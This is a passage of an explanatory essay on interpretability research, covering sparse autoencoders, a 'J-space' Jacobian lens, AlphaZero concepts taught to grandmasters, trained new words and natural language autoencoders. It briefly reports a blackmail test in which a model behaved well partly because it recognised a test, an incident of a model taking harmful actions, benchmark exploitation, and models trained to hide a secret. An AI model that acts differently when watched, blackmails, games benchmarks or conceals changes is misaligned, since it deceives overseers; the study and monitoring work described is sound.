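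Many labels are poor predictors of when a neuron or feature is active. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They reported that just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. These labels were for single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly to avoid this problem. Features from autoencoders are generally easier to label, but the share with poor labels depends on the autoencoder, the labelling model and the pass mark.

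Autoencoders also leave part of the activity unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. Each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activity. The unexplained part could include a concept that people lack, along with noise and ordinary concepts that the autoencoder failed to find.

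The features also change from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of the model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across runs. The problem appeared in three models and several types of autoencoder. It was worse for a widely used recent type than for the older type that penalises the sum of the feature strengths.

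Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one practical way of dividing up the activity, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. The other 70 per cent of features aren't necessarily spurious, because two runs may have divided the same activity differently. But a strange feature from a single run is weak evidence that the model has a strange concept.

### When nobody can label a feature

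Suppose an autoencoder finds a feature that nobody can label well. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that is active for all of the following:

- a deceptive promise in a conversation
- a deceptive cadence in music, where the chords set up an ending and then avoid it
- an exception that changes what a legal rule means
- a late branch that changes the result of a computer program
- a picture in which the most obvious object turns out to be part of the background

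Suppose "broken expectations" is the natural label for a feature, but it predicts the feature's activity poorly because the feature does not activate on jokes or plot twists. This could happen for several reasons, most of which do not involve concepts foreign to humans.

An autoencoder may have produced an unnamed feature by accident. Researchers can retrain the autoencoder with different starting values and see whether the feature returns. They can also change the feature's strength and see whether the model's output changes. Menon and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues cite, found autoencoder features that matched a meaningful property of the text but had little effect on what the model computed.

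The feature may also combine several ordinary concepts, perhaps because the training data rarely separated them or because the autoencoder had too few features to represent each one separately. Researchers could test this by writing new passages that each contain only one of the suspected concepts. If the feature is active both for surprising legal exceptions and for unsurprising legal Latin, it is probably a mixture.

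A feature may also go unnamed because the person reading its examples doesn't know enough. Someone who knew only programming or only music might miss the link between the musical examples and the code, while someone who knew both might quickly find a precise label. Showing the examples to people from several fields takes little effort compared with training an autoencoder, but an automated labelling system won't necessarily include that step.

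If all this fails, the feature is more likely to represent an unfamiliar concept. How much more likely depends on how hard people looked, because whether they find a label depends on them as well as on the feature. Even an unfamiliar concept might just be one that people hadn't thought of, and they might learn to recognise and name it after seeing two hundred examples.

### The J-space

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call this part the J-space in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares it to the small part of brain activity that people have access to, unlike the activity that adjusts their posture or controls their breathing.

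The method measures how a small change to the activity at one point in a text affects the words the model might produce there or later. If h is the activity at some layer and position, and h_final is the activity in the last layer at the same or a later position, the effect is a table of slopes called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

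The tool that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens multiplies any new activity by J, then applies the model's own final step for choosing words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. Because J is averaged across texts, the list reflects a general tendency to use a word rather than an effect in only one text.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time. So the lens can reveal an intermediate concept that the model uses, at least when the concept has a familiar name.

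About 25 of the J-space's word patterns are active at a time, and together they never explain more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random patterns would explain. Variance measures how much the activity changes, and a large change can carry trivial information, so this figure doesn't show what share of the model's concepts can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues also found that typically only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in the model's pattern for a particular concept was in the J-space. The rest belonged to the same nameable concept but had little influence on what the model reported. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 per cent.

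A test by Gurnee and colleagues shows that the lens can miss something as ordinary as the length of a line. They gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it was evidently keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but didn't change where the model broke its lines when continuing the passage.

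Anyone can understand "the number of characters in this line", but the model had used this information outside the J-space and moved it in when a question required it. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar with languages. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model gave "Bonjour" as the passage's word for hello, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they compared the J-space with features from sparse autoencoders, they found that the features outside it mostly concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

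These examples show that activity outside the J-space need not be alien, but they don't rule out alien concepts there. The lens was very unlikely to find one because it can return only words from the model's vocabulary. Even a familiar concept like "prompt injection" (text that hides instructions in a model's input) shows up as two separate words.

Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some of the lens's word lists, and they haven't measured how often this happens. They don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, concepts with no single-word name, or real content they fail to recognise. In one of their clearer examples, the lens produced words for a protein's biological function while the model was reading the protein's raw sequence. To a reader who doesn't know biochemistry, the sequence would be a string of letters, and a feature that responded to it might look alien.

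For safety, it matters which behaviours depend on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs of a test scenario that gave it the opportunity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a test, and researchers could discover this because the relevant concepts had names. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space altogether.

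### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to look deliberately for what these methods miss. To study xeno-representations, the distinctions in a model that have no adequate human counterpart, researchers must distinguish between locating a representation and interpreting it, which usually go together. Locating a representation means being able to find it again, measure it and change it. Interpreting it means saying what distinction it makes in terms that people understand. Researchers could do the first without the second, just as a seismologist could locate a tremor precisely without knowing what caused it.

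Pierucci and colleagues also argue that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts because many of its methods start with them. To train a probe, a simple detector for some property, a researcher needs examples already labelled with that property. Other methods compare a network's units with a fixed list of visual concepts, or start from a description of a personality trait and look for a matching direction. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe has shown no sign of other civilisations, because in both cases the result may depend on where people have looked.

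This criticism is fair for probes but applies less directly to sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, although researchers often judge an autoencoder by how many of its features they can label. The criticism also isn't evidence that xeno-representations exist, because a biased search would find mostly human concepts whether or not there was anything else to find. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap between human and model concepts, because language models learn mainly from human writing.

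The overlap may be smaller for models that learn from other kinds of data. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and some touch sensors record how a soft surface deforms. People have no ready-made words for most differences between such signals. Agents that learn to cooperate may also move away from human categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents started out communicating in human language, then drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for completing a task, though their messages remained useful to them. An unfamiliar code could still refer to familiar things, so drift in language doesn't prove that the agents formed new concepts.

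### Tests for a candidate

A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent accounts, while the structure itself stays stable.

The second condition calls for an experiment, since a pattern may accompany a behaviour without causing it. If Z is the strength of the candidate and Y is some measurable result, researchers look for

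P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where "do" means that they set the strength themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Almost any large disturbance will change a model's output, so they must also try random directions of the same size. And they should choose the candidate and the result Y on one set of data and test them on another, because a search through thousands of features and outcomes will turn up some striking coincidences.

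Y needn't be meaningful. One of Pierucci and colleagues' examples is the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". An effect like that would be bizarre, but anyone could count it, and it would be easy to describe once somebody had noticed it. Meeting the second condition is therefore no evidence that a concept is alien.

Even without a label for a candidate feature, researchers can find out which other representations lie close to it, which inputs activate it, and what stays the same when they transform the input. This information could help them predict the model's behaviour. It might even amount to a translation if a person could use it to sort new cases correctly.

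The third condition is the hardest to apply. Pierucci and colleagues don't say how many people must try to interpret a candidate, what expertise they need or how badly a label must perform. A candidate could meet the condition only until someone with the right expertise, such as a crystallographer, sees the examples. The first condition has problems too, because many features disappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder. A sensible search would start with the features that survive retraining and still have poor labels.

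### What the counting argument can and can't show

Pierucci and colleagues' counting argument proves that some possible distinctions have no finite description. It uses a method that Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions can be listed in order of length. If the network has infinitely many possible states, we can label some of them s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. We can then define a group that includes s₁ exactly when the first description on the list leaves it out, s₂ exactly when the second description leaves it out, and so on. This group differs from each description on the list in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out.

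(The rule itself looks like a finite description. Logicians deal with this by fixing the language of the list in advance, so that the rule belongs to a richer language. The richer language will then have gaps of its own.)

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with trained models. It works equally well for a glass of water, if we imagine that the water has infinitely many possible states. Water doesn't use concepts, so the proof doesn't show that a model uses indescribable ones.

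The argument also counts descriptions that give no interpretation. One of Pierucci and colleagues' examples of a description is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". By that standard, "states in which feature 4,017 exceeds 0.5" is a description too, even if nobody knows what feature 4,017 means. The proof therefore concerns distinctions that people couldn't even locate, whereas people can locate a xeno-representation but can't interpret it.

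Another reason to doubt that any real model uses a distinction with no finite description is that a trained model is a finite file of numbers and a program that runs it. The file, the program and an instruction about which value to read completely describe any distinction the model computes. For a model with billions of parameters, this description is useless to a human reader only because it is so long.

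### Has anything passed?

Pierucci and colleagues name several hypothetical candidates, such as the "echoid", which would make distant words more likely to share a particular letter, but they don't test any candidate. They also discuss a 2026 incident in which a Claude model took harmful actions while its written reasoning didn't reliably show what it had understood, but they say this isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

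Among known cases, non-robust image features probably come closest to being features that people can't name. Researchers can produce them reliably, and they change a classifier's output by design. People can't see them, though this may reflect the limits of human eyesight as much as a missing concept. DiscoRL's 600 unnamed predictions are easy to locate because each is a numbered output, and researchers have interpreted some of what they contain. Nobody has shown that a serious attempt to interpret the rest would fail.

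Researchers could use current tools to test whether people can learn these features. They could take features that reappear in most training runs, keep those with poor labels and a clear effect on the model's behaviour, and show examples to specialists from many fields. They could then test whether any specialist can predict when the feature is active in new examples, even without being able to explain how. If people could learn to predict most of the features, the poor labels would mainly reflect a lack of effort or expertise. Any features that nobody could learn would be the first real candidates for AI-invented concepts.

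## Teaching a machine's concepts to chess grandmasters

Researchers have run something close to this test in chess with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that human players didn't seem to have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

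AlphaZero still shares many concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's activity. Schut and colleagues looked for the concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and test for one by checking whether a second player can learn it and then do better at a task.

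### Finding a direction in the network

AlphaZero's network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and its search procedure uses those estimates to explore many possible continuations. For any position, researchers can therefore compare the line of play AlphaZero selects with one it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues ignore pairs of lines with similar ratings, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

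For the other pairs, they assume that the preferred line contains more of some concept than the worse line, or less of it if the plan is to prevent something. They also assume that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activity t moves into the worse one. The concept vector v is the list of numbers that solves

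minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here v · z means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Minimising the sum of sizes favours a vector made up mostly of zeros, which keeps irrelevant activity out of the concept. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably. (As written, a vector of nothing but zeros would meet every condition, so a working version needs the left side to exceed the right by some margin.)

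Suppose a layer contained only three numbers. After one move, they are (3, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 1) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (1, 3, 3) in the preferred line and (2, 2, 1) in the worse one. Only the second number is higher in the preferred line both times. The first is higher after one move but lower after two, and the third is the same in both lines after one move. With a required margin of 1, the smallest answer is v = (0, 1, 0).

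The relevant layers in AlphaZero contain 16,384 numbers, so a great many directions could fit a single pair of lines by chance. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem by adding worse lines that branch off later, after the preferred line's first move, its second, and so on. Each new line adds conditions that v has to meet.

The researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. Whatever the stronger version had learned since the weaker one was probably fairly advanced.

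### A network as the first pupil

Many of the resulting vectors were useless because they represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position. Before involving any grandmasters, Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept.

For each candidate, the researchers collected further positions, which they call prototypes, in which the same vector v separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, as the pupil. It had to have learned chess but not the concept, so they picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the pupil to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

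As a control for the general benefit of learning from a stronger player, other pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than pupils trained on a concept's prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Pupils trained on prototypes also got better at random positions, so they had gained some general skill as well.

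This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure for the choice of pupil, so it may include concepts for which no saved version did poorly enough to serve as the pupil, as well as concepts that a pupil failed to learn.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which the activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of the human directions and from k of AlphaZero's:

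novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In one late layer, activity from its games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the board positions were no more varied. But a direction isn't necessarily a useful idea. The comparison also covers only what people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents it, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in human games. "Novel" here means rare or absent in the record of human play, which doesn't mean that nobody has the concept.

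### Four grandmasters and their scores

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, identifies the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four hold or have held some kind of world title. To protect the players' privacy, Schut and colleagues publish the scores under numbers instead of names.

Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, players chose a move in every position and wrote down their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

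| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| **All** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** | **+22** |

Every player improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

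The players described some of the ideas as clever or new. One called a set of positions "very complicated", and another comment was about an idea that was hard to spot even with the solution in view. These comments show that the players found the moves surprising and could appreciate them afterwards, but not that they could find a similar move in a new position, so the scores matter more.

### The bishop that goes the long way round

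In one puzzle from early in a game, White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a sensible move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which gives White the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

That pawn matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop in AlphaZero's main line. White loses material, since a queen is usually counted as nine points and the other two pieces as six together, but comes out ahead because the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses.

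In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move on move 21 and later pushes a pawn away from its own king, giving up material to open the position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving where the pieces stand. They acknowledge that the link between the two puzzles isn't obvious. Their description would fit much strong chess, and nobody could use it to pick out the concept's positions from a mixed set. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero correct out of four to two.

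The researchers also compared the concept's vector with vectors for known chess concepts and found links to gaining space on White's side of the board and to recapturing pieces. These links show roughly how the concept relates to familiar ones, but they don't explain what makes it different.

### Did the players learn the concepts?

With four participants, the study could hardly settle this, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept was statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the formula treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent even though they came from four people.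 A cruder calculation uses only the direction of each change. If the scores for the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

Some pupil networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster did, so the scores can't separate learning a concept from getting used to the test. Ordinary practice seems an unlikely explanation, because grandmasters have solved chess puzzles all their lives and won't improve much by solving another dozen. A change of approach is more plausible. The first grandmaster's moves differed from AlphaZero's in all twelve initial puzzles. After seeing the solutions, any player would start to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one, and that alone might raise the score by a few points. Schut and colleagues mention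 this possibility and reply that top players already make a habit of looking for unobvious ideas. That may be true of their games, but it doesn't explain why the first grandmaster matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the initial puzzles.

The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises another doubt. Strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss one critical later move. In the bishop puzzle, for example, provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and the hard part is calculating that the queen sacrifice works. If so, AlphaZero may simply have calculated better than the grandmaster.

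An experiment could separate these explanations. One group of players would study a concept's prototypes, and another would study equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concept. Both groups would then attempt the same new puzzles. To reduce the role of calculation, researchers could also give players the winning lines and ask them to sort positions by concept.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment with this kind of comparison on a much simpler task. Generations of participants practised alone and then learned from a demonstrator in the previous generation. Some lineages started with an AI system and others were entirely human. Practice would help both, so it would not explain a lasting difference between them. Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study in this form.

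### Learning without a word for it

If the gains were at least partly real, a person can learn a machine's concept without having a name for it. Schut and colleagues never gave the players a label or a definition, or told them which puzzles belonged together. They argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new word, an approach some researchers have tried. Worked examples avoid this problem, and they meet the standard for a translation if the learner can handle new cases afterwards.

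A grandmaster who finds the bishop move can carry out the idea, and after studying AlphaZero's line probably knows why it works in that position. But the lesson doesn't show where the same idea would lose, because the concept was the right answer in every position the players studied and in every test puzzle. Chess players can find the exceptions by checking each new position with an engine.

Examples also won't work for every learner or every concept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people couldn't reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a machine-learning program had produced. The grandmasters could connect the examples to decades of chess, while Muggleton's participants had much less background to draw on. Someone with no experience of queen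 sacrifices would probably learn nothing from seeing twelve of AlphaZero's.

Machine-written explanations don't always help either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who received a language model's explanations of a strategy for choosing informative examples with a control group who learned by themselves with feedback. The explanations did not improve people's performance. The chess study had no such control group. Without one, any improvement during the 2025 trial's lessons could have been mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

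More recent work tries to put chess ideas into words and check the words automatically. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score an explanation by how well the patterns it names carry over to new positions. Leading language models did badly, often pointing to superficial facts about the board. Their method, BinProp, has a model look for properties that appear in one continuation but not another, the same kind of contrast that supplied the conditions for AlphaZero's concept vectors. It nearly tripled the average score and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. The score doesn't measure whether reading an explanation makes a player better, which would need a trial like the grandmasters'.

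The taught concepts may also depend on familiar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. It examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard games but falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. If AlphaZero's concepts are similarly tied to the usual setup, even a player who learned one perfectly could apply it only to a fairly narrow range of positions.

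### What the teachability filter hides

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, so the study can show that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are teachable. The results don't show what share of them are, because the 13 had already passed a filter that removed any concept a pupil network couldn't learn.

Many of the 97.6 per cent of vectors that failed were probably noise or fitted to a single position. Others may have represented concepts that the weaker version already had. The figure therefore also doesn't estimate the share of concepts that are untranslatable.

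The pupil was also a poor stand-in for a person. It had the same architecture as its teacher, had learned chess the same way, and was trained by adjusting its parameters to match the teacher's move probabilities. It might easily absorb a pattern too long for any person to grasp, while a grandmaster might need only one game to understand an idea that the pupil couldn't extract from its training set. So the filter could have let through concepts that people can't learn and discarded some that they can.

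The search had already left out other concepts, because it could find only those that correspond to a single direction in one layer, with few non-zero entries. Schut and colleagues note that concepts with a more complicated form may exist, and these seem most likely to be hard to teach.

To learn about the share of concepts that can't be translated, researchers would have to test some of the concepts that were filtered out. They could take vectors that fit many positions and affect AlphaZero's choice of move, but that no pupil learned, and give grandmasters their prototypes alongside those of the concepts that were kept. If several strong players repeatedly failed to learn a concept, that would be evidence that it is hard to pass on, though more examples or a better teacher might still help. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts, and Schut and colleagues suggest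 that unlimited time might have given them deeper insights.

### Why chess is the easy case

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because learning is easier to check there than in science or medicine. A program far stronger than the players supplied the expected answer to each puzzle, and wrong answers did no harm. Centuries of recorded games gave a fair picture of what people already knew, and four of the best players in the world were available as pupils. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare area where machine-discovered strategies have shaped how people solve problems, and cites evidence that human Go players improved markedly after the arrival of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program.

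Alignment research has fewer of these advantages. An AAR may work in a field too new for anyone to have the equivalent of a grandmaster's experience. Its results are also less trustworthy than AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, which is what a chess player wants to learn. Training by benchmark score can reward a technique that exploits the benchmark, and a person who learned the concept behind that technique would learn to exploit the benchmark too.

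*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a test that would carry over to alignment: whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. For an AAR's technique, the most useful version would test whether researchers can predict failures. They could study a dozen training runs, including some where the technique worked and some where it failed, while a control group studied runs of an unrelated technique. Both groups would then predict the results of new runs. The methods in Anthropic's August experiment each took about half an hour to train on a small model, so researchers could check the predictions quickly. The new runs could cover new datasets and somewhat larger models, but not the more capable systems that nobody has built yet, where a wrong prediction would matter most.

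## Names, descriptions and the risk of a false translation

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned them from worked examples, without names or definitions. An alignment team will usually need names and descriptions too, because it has to write down what a technique is for, discuss whether it suits a new model, and pass it on to colleagues who never saw the examples. Researchers have tried inventing new words, generating descriptions of a model's internal activity, and training models to show work that others can check.

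### New words for a machine's concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines sort the world differently, so a human word can mislead when we apply it to a machine's concept. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that roughly tracked how positive a text was, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new word, as a reminder that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

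It may be possible to describe any concept at length in ordinary English. But without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't build words like "houseboat". A good word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" is too general to convey much.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that models will come to share our concepts just by getting larger, and they expect the concepts of superhuman machines to differ from ours even more. Whether more capable models have stranger concepts is still an open question.

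Their method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers through which a language model takes in words. The researchers add a new word w with its own embedding E_w. They put the word in prompts, pair each prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, and adjust only the new embedding:

minimise over E_w: average of L(x, y₊, y₋)

The loss L falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answers. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

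In one experiment, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Google's Gemma model never met the length limit when the request used "ensure", but it did so much more often when the request used the new word.

The researchers used another new word to ask Gemma for varied answers. They tested it by having Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance of finding the right number within ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰), and more than 99 per cent within 40. Without the new word, Gemma had only about a 20 per cent chance even with 100 guesses, because it strongly favours 5 and 7. The word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

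Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to humans, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word to make Gemma favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. On average, Gemma scored its answers to "extremely" requests 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to "extremely not" requests 3.2. People could use the word to request answers that Gemma scores highly, but they still had to read the answers to find out what Gemma scores highly.

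### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for a later Gemma model. The words stood for seven simple qualities, such as brevity and flattery, which were never described to the model. They then asked the model to explain the words by giving synonyms and answering open questions, such as what kind of answers the word referred to. A stronger model condensed the replies into a long description.

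To check these accounts, they replaced the new word in a prompt with the description or synonym. They then measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples it closed, which is the same kind of fraction as PGR:

| Quality | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
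| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average of all seven qualities** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

The long descriptions mostly worked, but a model read them in this test, and a person might read them differently. In an informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a request for brevity, which few people would do, and the researchers call it a machine-only synonym.

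The description for wrong answers has a similar problem. It tells the model to be confused or unhelpful, to use random words or strings of characters, and to avoid complete sentences. Following it produced answers that scored as even more wrong than the training examples, but a reader would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent answer with a false date as an example of the same concept.

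New words can be most useful where people have no good description. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality that people can't easily judge by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the word and 28 per cent when given five examples instead. An alignment team could likewise name an AAR's concept and use the name in instructions long before anyone understood it. But being able to use the name wouldn't show the team why the concept works or when it fails.

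### Turning internal activity into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal activity in words without anyone first choosing a concept to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an NLA built from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes the activity from a single layer at a single point in a text and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the original activity.

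If h is the original activity and ĥ is the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activity) / (average error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activity gives an error of 3, the share explained is 0.7. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remainder is what the description didn't capture, which could include noise, ordinary details that didn't fit in the text, and concepts the verbaliser couldn't put into words.

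Training the two copies only to reduce the rebuilding error does not reward readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the rebuilding improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. Claude had to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about", so Claude's assumptions may have shaped the descriptions.

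The method has already helped researchers find a fault they hadn't thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had decided early on that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers therefore looked for and found training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

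*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between two models' activity. It compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the originals, and recovered the word for most of them. Developers could use the same idea to describe how training with an AAR's technique changes a model's activity. This would be more useful than a description of the technique's code, because it might reveal a change that the agent didn't intend or report.

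NLAs can also recover information that a model has but doesn't report well. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B passages of writing and asked it to identify the author's age group or native language, or the period when the passage was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activity than when it read the passage.

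### What the rebuilding score misses

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an NLA's text can contain enough information to identify a pattern of activity while giving a false account of what the pattern does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev. The system's explanations picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the two halves of the system worked together, not that the descriptions were good.

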